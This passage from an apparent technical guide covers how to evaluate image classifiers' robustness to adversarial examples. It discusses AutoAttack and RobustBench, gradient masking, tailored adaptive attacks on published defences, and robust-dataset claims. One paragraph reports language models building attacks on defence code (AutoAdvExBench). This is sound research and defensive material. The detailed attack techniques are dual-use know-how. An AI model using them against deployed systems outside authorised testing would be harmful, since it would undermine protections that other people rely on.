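Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, measured this on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and an ℓ1 budget of 2,000/255. Each budget permits changes that the other forbids. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so an attacker can change pixel values by 2,000 brightness levels in total, enough to move seven values across their full range. The ℓ∞ budget permits a change of only four levels per value, but an attacker can change all 3,072 values, for a total of up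 to 12,288 levels.

| Attacks used in training | Worst of the two kinds on each image | Average of the two scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ∞ | 16.4% | 44.9% |
| ℓ1 | 53.1% | 60.0% |
| The stronger of the two on each image | 61.1% | 64.1% |

The network trained on ℓ∞ attacks kept 71.0% accuracy against them. That figure may be sound, but accuracy falls to 16.4% when an attacker can choose either kind of change for each input. The average accuracy across the two kinds, 44.9%, hides most of the problem.

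Training one network on both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks helped a lot, but it still lost some accuracy compared with training a separate network for each. The separate networks reached 71.0% against ℓ∞ and 66.2% against ℓ1, so a single network that matched both could have scored 66.2% against an attacker who picks the worse of the two. The best single network scored 61.1%.

Tramèr and Boneh proved that the conflict can be unavoidable in an artificial two-class problem. One strong feature usually equals the label, +1 or −1, and each of many weak features has a small mean of +η or −η, with the same sign as the label. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η can shift all the weak features to match the other class. An input with a strong feature of +1 and weak features typical of −1 could therefore be a +1 example after the ℓ∞ attack or a −1 example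 after the ℓ1 attack, and nothing in the input distinguishes the two. Any answer is wrong in one of these cases, so the average error over the two attacks is at least one half. Real images needn't have this structure, and the smaller loss on CIFAR-10 suggests that the conflict is milder there.

An attacker can also combine different kinds of change in one image. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ∞ changes and small rotations and shifts. Its accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one kind for each image, but 56.0% when the attacker could divide the budget between them. For another network, combining ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

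Each norm also needs its own check for gradient masking. Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST network trained on ℓ∞ attacks seemed to resist ℓ1 and ℓ2 gradient attacks, yet attacks that used only its predicted class broke it. Its first layer had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black, and an ℓ∞ attack within the budget can't raise them past that threshold. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack can, but the gradient for a black pixel is zero until its value crosses the threshold, so PGD gets no signal to raise it. Networks trained on all three kinds of attack learned the same thresholding and kept only about 50% accuracy once the test included gradient-free attacks.

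A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), suggested that random restarts might lower some of Tramèr and Boneh's figures. But Tramèr and Boneh's paper lists 20 restarts for its gradient attacks on CIFAR-10, so the suggestion may not apply to the results above.

### What RobustBench accepts and what its leaders score

In RobustBench, the public ranking built on AutoAttack, each list for adversarial attacks covers one dataset, one norm and one budget. The maintainers run AutoAttack on the submitted models themselves, and a separate column shows the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained for each model with any attack.

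Croce and colleagues exclude three types of model because no standard test works reliably on them:

- models whose gradients are generally zero;
- models with random outputs;
- models that run an optimisation loop during prediction.

These rules exclude many of the defences in earlier sections, such as thermometer encoding, random resizing and Defense-GAN. The maintainers acknowledge that the exclusions may bias the ranking. A defence's absence from the list is therefore no evidence of how strong it is, and an AutoAttack score for an excluded type of defence doesn't carry the same weight as a listed score.

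AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness even when the model follows all three rules. On k-Winners-Take-All, Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient attacks finished. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, and accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. Because of this case, AutoAttack now warns users whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points, which is 20 images on the full CIFAR-10 test set.

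RobustBench lists Rebuffi and colleagues' largest network at 64.64% without this warning, so the higher figure in their paper for the gradient attacks is almost certainly the copying error suspected earlier.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) analysed 186 adversarially trained models from four of the lists. The newest model dated from 2024, so the leading results probably didn't change during 2025 or the first half of 2026. All four leaders come from MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies networks after training.

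| List | Clean accuracy of the leader | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The two CIFAR-10 figures differ by 12 points, but they come from different networks tested under different threat models, and neither predicts how its network would score on the other list. Scores on the ℓ∞ list had risen substantially before new entries stopped. Mądry and colleagues' network scores 44.04% there, and the leader in 2021 scored 66.56%. The lack of new entries could mean that researchers have stopped improving these scores or just that they have stopped submitting models.

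The robust models were also less accurate on clean inputs. Where he could find figures, Bunzel compared them with ordinary networks of the same design, and the average loss ranged from 4.0 points on the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 list to 14.0 on the CIFAR-100 list.

### A front end that defeats the suite

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, produced models that score well under AutoAttack but have almost no robustness. They placed a small denoising network, the front end, before an ordinary classifier. They froze the classifier and trained the front end on adversarial examples for at most one epoch, with a learning rate of about one millionth. The trained front end still returned images almost unchanged.

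50-step PGD hardly affected the combined front end and classifier, even though nothing in the design should block gradients. Every operation has a usable derivative, and a skip connection carries the image directly past the denoising layers, which normally helps gradients flow. Boytsov and colleagues attacked the model successfully with BPDA, taking the gradient from the classifier alone.

They also built randomised ensembles, which pick one of three networks at random for each prediction. The table gives their results for ResNet-18, a common type of network, on 500 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255.

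| Model | Clean | PGD | Square Attack | BPDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One network | 91% | 0% | 1% | not run |
| One network with a front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random choice of three networks | 92% | 2% | 76% | not run |
| Random choice of three, each with a front end | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The front end alone stopped PGD but not Square Attack, while randomness alone did the reverse. Randomness probably stopped Square Attack because an apparent improvement could come from a different network answering rather than from the search's latest change. The model with both resisted both attacks. Running different attacks helps only if at least one of them can overcome every obstacle in the defence, and here none could. APGD with averaged gradients, followed by Square Attack, still left this ensemble at 70%.

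The failure was even worse when the classifier had been adversarially trained at a small budget of 2/255. A single such network with a front end kept 92.4% accuracy after all of AutoAttack's gradient attacks, but only 41.0% after Square Attack. An ensemble that picked one of three such networks at random kept 90.8% after the gradient attacks and Square Attack, about 15 points above the current leader on RobustBench. But its accuracy fell to 18.2% when Boytsov and colleagues tested it on adversarial examples made against the classifiers without their front ends.

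RobustBench's rules exclude random models, so this case doesn't show that its figures are wrong. The single networks would have set off the Square Attack warning. But anyone can download AutoAttack and run it on an ineligible model. According to Boytsov and colleagues, the software then gives a warning that is easy to miss and suggests its version for random defences. That version contains only gradient attacks. It leaves out Square Attack, the one part that could have exposed the masking, so Boytsov and colleagues had to add it themselves.

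Randomness alone wasn't the problem, because AutoAttack can work against a random ensemble whose gradients are usable. In a control experiment, Boytsov and colleagues built ensembles from three different types of adversarially trained network, without front ends. The ensembles' accuracy was 64% to 67% under plain PGD and 29% to 47% under AutoAttack, slightly below the average for their individual members under PGD.

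The earlier checks would have caught the front end's masked gradients. Accuracy fell unusually slowly as the budget grew and didn't reach zero even when the attacker could change every pixel completely. On the single networks, a version of PGD that estimates the gradient from small changes in the output also did far better than ordinary PGD, whereas ordinary PGD does better on a typical adversarially trained network. This is a good reason to run those checks before AutoAttack, and to repeat them if its score looks surprisingly high.

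### Cost and overfitting to a fixed suite

The cascade makes AutoAttack practical, but robust models still take a lot of computation to test because more of their images go through every attack. With the settings above, and two forward passes for each FAB step, an image that the model classifies correctly under every attack needs about 7,800 forward passes through the network and 1,900 backward passes for gradients. An image that the model misclassifies under the first attack needs about 100 of each. Twenty-step PGD needs 20 of each.

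Testers often save time by using fewer images. With 500 images and an accuracy near 50%, the 99% margin of error is about six points either way. A sample that size is more than enough to show that a model claimed to have 90% accuracy really has less than 20%, but it is too small to rank two defences a point or two apart. When a defence is slow to test, running every kind of attack on a few hundred images makes more sense than running one attack on all of them.

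A fixed suite can also become less useful as people adapt to it. Croce and colleagues noted that researchers keep testing new attacks on the same few adversarially trained models. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the best and second-best known attacks differed by only 0.03 percentage points, or three images. An attack that beats the others on that network may be no better than them on other models.

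Designers can also unintentionally tune a defence to the suite. A designer who tries twenty versions and keeps the one with the highest AutoAttack score may have selected the version whose weaknesses AutoAttack is most likely to miss. The front-end models show that AutoAttack can miss a great deal, and that a small change to the training recipe can easily cause this. One precaution is to use an attack that needs little compute during development, and to save AutoAttack and at least one attack from outside it for the finished design. If the outside attack breaks many images that AutoAttack missed, the designer should report the combined score and find out why before changing the defence again.

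## Build an attack for the particular defence

AutoAttack left k-Winners-Take-All with 18.50% robust accuracy, while an attack built for that defence left it with 0.16%. A fixed suite will always have gaps like this because its designers chose its losses before seeing the defence. If a defence adds a detector, for example, AutoAttack optimises against the classifier but not the detector.

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using everything the attacker knows about it and staying within the threat model. They liken a final adaptive attack to a final evaluation on test data. If the designers change the defence, they need a new attack, since rerunning the old one only shows whether the change stopped that attack.

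In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined 13 defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. Most of the original papers had included an adaptive attack, but the team found a better one for every defence. Designers had often reused, unchanged, an attack that had broken an earlier defence. The team's informal rule is that, for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but still isn't robust.

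### The procedure

The team's method comes down to seven steps.

1. Read the code and write down what the defence computes when it makes a prediction. The theory behind it may not matter. One of the 13 papers proposed a new training loss and contained many proofs, but its network simply checked which of several fixed points, one per class, lay nearest to the image's features. Pushing the features straight towards each wrong point cut accuracy from 24% to under 0.5%.
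2. Look for oddities in the published results. An attack that takes the defence into account should do much better than one that ignores it, and an attack with no budget should always succeed. Turn each oddity into a guess about what went wrong in the test.
3. Find the part that stops ordinary attacks and deal with it first. One classifier combined three networks and four scoring terms, but only one term differed much between classes. Attacking that term alone brought accuracy below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.
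4. Write the simplest loss that covers everything the answer depends on, including any processing of the image before classification. Add further terms only when the simple loss has failed, because several terms can pull the attack in different directions.
5. Check that a higher loss brings the attack closer to success. If a perfect optimiser could maximise the loss without fooling the defence, the loss is wrong.
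6. Choose a way to raise the loss, and run it until more steps and restarts stop helping. With k-Winners-Take-All, tiny changes to the image make the loss jump, so the team averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image.
7. If the attack still fails, find out why and return to step 2.

Whichever part the attack targets, the tester must score the altered images on the complete defence. An attack can succeed without following every step. EMPIR, another of the 13, takes a majority vote of three networks, and the team attacked the average of their probabilities. That loss fails the test in step 5, because two networks can outvote the third, but the attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

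### Results for the thirteen defences

The table covers the eight defences for which the paper gives CIFAR-10 accuracy before and after. The budget is 0.031 (about 8/255) unless the table lists a different one.

| Defence | Earlier attack | New attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| New training loss (nearest fixed point) | 24% | under 0.5% |
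| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity, budget 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| EMPIR | 13.5% at a budget of 0.1 | 1.5% |
| Mixup inference (blends the input with other images) | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net (deletes and reconstructs pixels) | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, classifier plus detectors | 30% | 11% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, detectors alone | 55% | 37% |

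The other five did no better. Two image detectors caught none of the new adversarial examples. A detector for speech recognition raised the size of the change an attacker needed only from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536. One defence had a reported accuracy of over 75% on MNIST when the attacker could change 55 pixels, but changing a median of 14.8 pixels was enough to fool it, about the same as for an undefended network. The accuracy of the classifier with four scoring terms fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 once the team targeted its internal features.

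Some of the remaining accuracy had little to do with the defence. The network used with mixup inference scored 42.5% without it. ME-Net made adversarial training less effective, since the same type of network keeps over 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone. Its designers probably trained it on an attack too weak to find the combined model's worst cases. Twelve of the 13 design teams replied to Tramèr and colleagues and confirmed that the attacks worked.

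### One defence from claim to collapse

The error-correcting defence gives each class a code of zeros and ones and trains a separate network to predict each digit. It then chooses the class whose code is closest to the networks' outputs. Ten classes need at least four digits, and extra digits let the system tolerate some errors. The designers hoped an image that fooled one network would not fool the others, and they reported 57% accuracy.

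The first clue was in the designers' own results. Accuracy was still nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, which is large enough to turn any image flat grey and should therefore reduce accuracy to about 10%. The designers had taken the drop in accuracy as evidence against gradient masking, but it was too small to support that conclusion.

The cause was in the code, which passed each network's output z through a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), to map it to a value between 0 and 1. The program then took a logarithm, applied a softmax to turn the scores into probabilities, and took another logarithm to compute the loss. In single precision, the sigmoid of 18 rounds to exactly 1, so the slope computed from it is zero.

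Tramèr and colleagues attacked the defence by removing the sigmoid and the first logarithm, and replacing cross-entropy with a loss based on the gap between the correct class's score and the highest wrong one. Accuracy fell below 20%. They then aimed at each of the nine wrong classes in turn, started five times from random points, and kept any adversarial example found during the search. This brought accuracy below 5%. The techniques were all well known, and the hard part was finding where this defence's arithmetic failed.

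### Choosing a loss when there is a detector

Asymmetrical adversarial training was harder for the team to attack because its designers seemed to have done everything right. It trains one detector for each class. In one version, an ordinary classifier assigns the image to a class, and that class's detector then accepts or rejects the image.

The designers' attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. If the classifier now calls a cat a dog, only the dog detector's score matters, but the attack may raise the truck detector's score instead. For each wrong class, the new attack makes the classifier choose that class and then raises the score of its detector. It reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%, with the detectors set to reject 5% of clean images. In the version that used only detectors, doubling the steps to 200 and adding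 ten restarts improved the attack by about one more percentage point, so the team thought its figures were close to the true values.

*The Odds are Odd* proposes another detector, which adds random noise to the image and checks how the logits change. PGD makes the network unusually confident in its wrong answer, while attacks that look for the smallest change stop so close to the boundary that noise moves the image back across it. The detector detects both. Its designers had tried PGD with EOT, which makes the image less sensitive to noise but leaves the confidence too high. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a normal image from another class and altered the input until it produced the same logits. This attack lowered the detection rate from the reported 71.4% to 17%, or to 10% for a version with ten kinds of noise. Averaging the attack's loss over the noise lowered it to 0%.

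### Defences that optimise during prediction

Some test-time defences run an optimisation loop on every input, either to clean the image or to adjust the network. Croce, Gowal and colleagues tested nine of them in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022). They call these defences adaptive because they adjust to each input, which is different from the sense used in "adaptive attacks". The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 (2/255 for closed-loop control). The base model is the same network without the test-time defence.

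| Defence | Reported | Re-measured | Base model | Prediction time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SODEF | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Closed-loop control | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| HD | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversaries | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Self-supervised purification | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| ATLD+ | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| AID-Purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
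| Natural supervision | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| ADP | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

The loop inside the defence is the main obstacle for the attacker, and Croce and colleagues got around it in several ways:

- Differentiate through it. ADP's designers had replaced the loop with the identity function when computing gradients, which was unnecessary because every operation in it has a usable derivative. The exact gradient, averaged over 200 random draws, cut accuracy to 33.7%.
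- Let the loop finish, then hold its result fixed. Closed-loop control adds corrections to the network's internal values, and its designers had argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible. Croce and colleagues treated the finished corrections as constants and computed the gradient through the final prediction. The same 20 steps of PGD then left 9.5% accuracy instead of 34.5%.
- Use the images produced along the way. Against self-supervised purification, they averaged the gradients at the intermediate images, so that the attack pushed all of them towards a wrong answer.
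- Shorten the loop. They attacked HD with five of its 20 steps and then scored the images on the full version.
- Attack the base model and try the results on the defence. This worked on SODEF, whose designers had done the same with AutoAttack. But AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, so most of the images they tried had not changed at all. On 1,000 images, that method left 60.9% accuracy, while images from Auto-PGD left 52.2%.

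The anti-adversary defence cannot make a network more robust, because it alters the image to make the network more confident in the class it has already chosen. Apart from rounding errors, the predicted class stays the same. An attack that uses only the predicted class left both the defence and its base model with 66.6% accuracy. Adversarial examples made on the base model lowered both to 63.7%, which is the better estimate of their robustness.

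None of the five defences built on an already robust model improved its measured score, and four lowered it. The losses of one or two points are uncertain, because both figures are upper bounds and a slightly weaker attack on the base model would produce the same gap. But such small differences don't justify a prediction that takes 46 or 407 times as long. ADP added some robustness to a network that had none, but an adversarially trained network does better with one pass. Croce and colleagues also attacked ADP for only ten steps, so its score of 33.7% may still be too high.

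### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

The 2024 re-evaluation of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence shows how much each adaptation contributes. The defence uses an operation called CrossMax to combine the class scores from its layers. CrossMax rescales the scores and then takes the third highest for each class. Zhang and colleagues computed their attack on a copy that used a plain average instead, then tested the resulting images on the real defence. In the table, each row after the PGD row adds a change to the attack in the row above it. The results are for 100 images from each dataset.

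| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and random draws, different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from replacing one operation, which no fixed suite would have known to do.

Part of the evidence for the defence had been visual. Attacking a blank image towards "cat" produced cat-like patterns, as it does with many robust models, and the designers could reasonably take this as a sign that the gradients worked. ME-Net's gradients had also looked meaningful, but both networks had little robustness.

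### Adaptive tests in 2025 and 2026

Adaptive attacks are now common in new papers, but many still aren't tailored closely enough to the defence. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes a defence that misleads attackers who can see only a model's output scores. It tests the defence with EOT and a recent attack designed to learn a defence's pattern, and its main result is for whichever attack did better. EOT works by averaging, which, as the paper notes, removes random noise but not a consistent bias, so it could hardly have hurt a defence that relies on consistent bias. The pattern-learning attack is more relevant, but it also came from earlier work.

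Attacks on purification defences can fail because they approximate the gradient badly. *PurSAMERE* (2026) gives the attacker full knowledge of the classifier, the purifier and even the random seed, but the attacker still uses BPDA with an approximate gradient, for 20 or 200 steps. More steps can't correct a gradient that points the wrong way, so the result depends on how close the approximation is. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that blurring filters and JPEG compression stay close to the identity function, so the identity approximates them well. The same approximation worked much less well for diffusion-based purifiers, which alter even clean images substantially, so surviving this attack is weak evidence that a diffusion defence is robust.

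*Keep It Real* is more thorough. It tests defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it, and attacks them with the true gradient and several approximations of it. Accuracy collapsed with one compressor but fell only a little with two others, which reconstruct images with realistic detail. However, at a perturbation budget of 16/255, a learned approximation sometimes beat the true gradient, which suggests that some gradient masking remained.

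Even an undefended model can need its own attack. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studied networks that read ballots and were often so confident that their gradients rounded to zero. AutoAttack's DLR loss would normally avoid this, but its denominator includes the third-highest logit, and these networks had only two classes. A modified version of the loss solved the problem.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) identifies adversarial training as the approach that still works against adaptive attacks, though it scales poorly to large models and doesn't generalize to other threat models. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that fixed tests also often overstate how well defences protect language-model agents.

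### Can a program build the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks can't be automated. A year later, *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) introduced a tool that builds attacks from techniques used in earlier adaptive attacks and tunes them to the defence. On ten of 24 defences, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the rest it did about as well or better. The paper rightly claims to automate only part of the process, because a search through known techniques can't find a flaw that requires a new one.

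Language models could in principle read a defence's code and build an attack for it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (*AutoAdvExBench*, 2025) tested them on 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 tidied-up versions from a self-study course. An attack succeeded if it reduced accuracy to less than half of the accuracy on clean images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course versions. The best result on the published code was 11 of 51, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

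That model got 31 of the 51 defences to run on an image and return class scores, and obtained gradients for 22. Its FGSM attack worked on 13 and its PGD attack on 11. When the gradients were masked, it never found the right repair. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a programming library, because the models kept calling functions that version doesn't have. The models date from early 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to what later ones can do. The cost was already low, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, so such an agent would be worth running as an extra attack even if it often fails.

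### The objection that results depend on the attacker

An adaptive attack has no standard settings. If one team cuts its defence's accuracy to 50% and another cuts a different defence's accuracy to 40%, the second team may just have tried harder. Designers also have little incentive to break their own defences. A fixed suite avoids much of this, because everyone runs the same attacks and readers can compare the scores.

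The objection is a good reason to run a fixed suite as a minimum check, but the suite isn't enough on its own, because two defences can have comparable scores that are both wrong. Tramèr and colleagues recommend that authors concentrate entirely on adaptive attacks and move the standard ones to an appendix. It seems more useful to report both the suite's score, for comparison, and the per-input worst case over all attacks, as the estimate of robustness.

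The attacker's skill also matters less when an attack succeeds than when it fails, because anyone can check a saved adversarial example against the defence, however it was made. A failed attack can mislead even people with complete access to the defence, as Zhang and colleagues found with their own white-box test of CLIPure.

Competent attackers may also get more similar results than the objection implies. Zhang and colleagues' PGD attack reduced the accuracy of "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" on CIFAR-10 to 11.3%, and a second group working at the same time reached 13.8% with Auto-PGD. Both groups had thought of removing CrossMax. Much of the skill is also patient tuning of the attack's settings. Against ensemble diversity, Tramèr and colleagues cut accuracy from 48% to 26% by tripling the step size alone, and to 10% by also running 250 steps.

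### What to publish

Outsiders can only attack a defence that they can run. Carlini and colleagues found 211 sufficiently different defence papers with public code, but after a few hours' work on each they could run the code for only 46. The usual causes were outdated libraries and missing instructions for installing the software or training the model. Authors who want others to test their work should release:

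- The complete defence, with the exact library versions and a short script that classifies one image. Croce and colleagues had to write HD themselves from the paper's description.
- The trained weights behind every headline figure. The designers of "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" reported up to 72% on CIFAR-10 with larger models that they didn't release, so Zhang and colleagues had to test smaller ones.
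- Every setting used at prediction time, including any random sampling and any outside images. For closed-loop control, Croce and colleagues had to guess undocumented settings and got 34.5% where the paper had reported 50%, before they had even adapted the attack.
- The threat model, stating what the attacker knows about the randomness and whether the attacker can alter one image or a whole batch. The natural-supervision defence compares each image with others in its batch, so this changes the test.
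- The attack code and the altered images. For the speech detector, Tramèr and colleagues suspected a fault in the original attack but couldn't confirm it without the code.
- The attacks that failed, with accuracy at several budgets and step counts. Other people can then start from the most promising attempt.
- The time and memory that one prediction takes. Natural supervision needed several GPUs at its original batch size of 512, and Croce and colleagues had to reduce it to 50, which may have weakened the defence.

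## Test a claim that training data alone make a model robust

The defences so far change how a model trains or makes predictions. Some researchers have instead changed only the training images. If ordinary training on the right images produced a robust model, one group could build the dataset once, and everyone who used it could avoid the extra computation of adversarial training.

A tester needs to look for masked gradients even when the defence is only a dataset, which has no code that could interfere with an attack. One small network trained on a supposedly robust version of CIFAR-10 kept 52.9% accuracy under PGD and 0.0% under AutoAttack.

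### Building a robust dataset

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues built the best-known dataset of this kind. They argued that ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that an attacker can reverse with a tiny change to the input.

Their definitions are for two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if, for some ρ > 0,

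> E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

and robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst permitted change, so that for some γ > 0,

> E[ min over δ within the budget of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful feature is non-robust if the second average is negative.

If a dataset contained only robust features that were useful, ordinary training should learn only those. Nobody can list the features in CIFAR-10, so Ilyas and colleagues used whatever an adversarially trained network relied on. They took these features from the network's representation, the output of its last layer but one, and wrote g(x) for the representation of image x. For every training image they then looked for a new image with nearly the same representation:

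> x_r = the valid image z that minimises ‖g(z) − g(x)‖₂

The construction has five steps.

1. Train a ResNet-50, a common type of residual network, on PGD examples with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. For each training image x with label y, pick another training image at random, whatever its class.
3. Alter the random image by gradient descent, in 1,000 steps of length 0.1, until its representation is close to g(x). The only limit is that pixel values must stay in the valid range.
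4. Save the result with the label y.
5. Train a new network on the saved images in the ordinary way, and test it on the original, unaltered test images.

Suppose x is a frog and the random image is a truck. The descent adds the features the robust network uses to recognise a frog and leaves the rest of the truck image unchanged. For other frogs, the descent starts from images of cats, ships or birds, so the leftover features are no more common in one class than in another and can't help a new network predict the label.

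This argument assumes that the descent doesn't change any feature it isn't directly optimising. Ilyas and colleagues state this assumption, but they had no way to enforce it. If the descent also adds faint patterns to the image that correlate with "frog", a new network can learn those instead.

The table shows their CIFAR-10 results. They built the control dataset the same way, but with an ordinary network instead of the adversarially trained one.

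| Training | Clean | ℓ2 budget 0.25 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset started from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Ordinary, control dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

They concluded that vulnerability to adversarial examples is partly a property of the data and not only of the training method. They didn't claim to match adversarial training, which scored 34 points higher at the smaller budget and 49 points higher at the larger one. Part of the gap came from ordinary overfitting. At a budget of 0.25, their network scored 77.33% on the robust training images and 62.49% on unseen images altered in the same way. The further drop to 48.27% on the standard test set came from the difference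 between altered and natural images.

Their attacks were thorough for 2019. They used up to 2,500 PGD steps, searched over step sizes, and tried a loss by Carlini and Wagner that compares logits directly. Accuracy never fell by more than two points, but all of these attacks followed the network's gradients.

### The re-test at 8/255

Tsilivis and colleagues set out to build a better robust dataset and then tested the 2019 construction alongside their own. Their method, adv-KIP, uses kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new image from its similarity to every training image:

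> f(x) = K(x, X)ᵀ · K(X, X)⁻¹ · Y

In the formula, X is the set of training images, Y their labels, and K a table of similarities. The similarity measure describes how an infinitely wide neural network learns. The formula gives the trained model's prediction without any training, so it can be used to calculate how changing any training pixel would affect the model's errors. The method attacks a batch of images with PGD, adjusts the training images and labels to reduce the errors on the attacked batch, and repeats until robust accuracy on held-out images stops rising.

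The attack inside the loop was essential. An earlier version of the method, designed only to shrink datasets, produced models with at most 2.5% accuracy under FGSM.

For the comparison, they rebuilt the 2019 dataset using a ResNet-50 that they had adversarially trained against ℓ∞ changes. They then trained four kinds of network on each dataset. The table gives accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, under 20-step PGD and under AutoAttack (AA).

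| Network | 2019 method, PGD | 2019 method, AA | adv-KIP, PGD | adv-KIP, AA | Adversarial training, PGD | Adversarial training, AA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple CNN (three convolutional layers) | 52.91% | 0.00% | 67.03% | 0.00% | 31.49% | 26.18% |
| AlexNet | 25.64% | 0.02% | 49.06% | 0.89% | 24.41% | 18.95% |
| VGG11 | 34.64% | 0.40% | 53.18% | 0.27% | 24.88% | 24.09% |
| ResNet20 | 7.35% | 0.00% | 0.20% | 0.00% | 39.17% | 35.35% |

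Under PGD alone, the simple CNN trained on adv-KIP data looked far more robust than its adversarially trained counterpart, with 67% accuracy against 31%. AutoAttack reversed the order. It lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks by at most five and a half points, so the zeros elsewhere in the table can't be explained by an attack that breaks every network. On MNIST, a small network trained on adv-KIP data fell from 97% under PGD to 0% under AutoAttack, while an adversarially trained network kept 88.77%.

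### Overconfidence and vanishing gradients

Tsilivis and colleagues also ran each part of AutoAttack separately. Against the simple CNN trained on adv-KIP data, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 66.33% accuracy, while targeted Auto-PGD, FAB and Square Attack each left 0.03% or less. Square Attack, a black-box attack, beat the white-box Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, which is a familiar sign of masked gradients.

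The targeted Auto-PGD does use gradients, however, and it reduced accuracy to zero. The gradients of the logits must therefore still have pointed towards adversarial examples. This information disappeared when an attack computed a cross-entropy loss from the logits.

Tsilivis and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. Their networks gave one class a probability close to 100% for almost every test image, whether or not that class was correct. Adversarially trained networks were less confident than their accuracy justified. During training, the loss and its gradient shrank towards zero on correctly classified test images and grew on misclassified ones.

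Both trends follow from the earlier formula for the cross-entropy gradient. When a network classifies an image correctly with very high confidence, every term is close to zero. When it is wrong with very high confidence, the terms for the correct class and the predicted class keep almost their full weight, so the gradient grows with the logits. Training that keeps inflating the logits therefore removes the gradient on correctly classified images, which are the only ones left to attack.

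The timing fits this account. On adv-KIP data, the simple CNN's accuracy under PGD began to rise only after about 250 epochs, when the training loss had already reached zero. By then the network had no training errors left to correct, but it could still lower the loss by becoming more confident. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that the rise came late because their formula describes networks at the end of training, and both explanations could be true.

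ℓ∞ PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so either many of the gradients had rounded to exactly zero or the remaining signs did not help the attack. Dividing the logits by a constant before the attack would help show which happened.

Tsilivis and colleagues chose the learning rate and when to stop training by accuracy under PGD, which may have inflated their PGD scores further. When some settings mask gradients more than others, this rule selects the ones that mask the most. That could explain part of the 67% accuracy under PGD, but it can't explain why accuracy fell to zero under AutoAttack.

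### Smaller budgets and the ℓ2 norm

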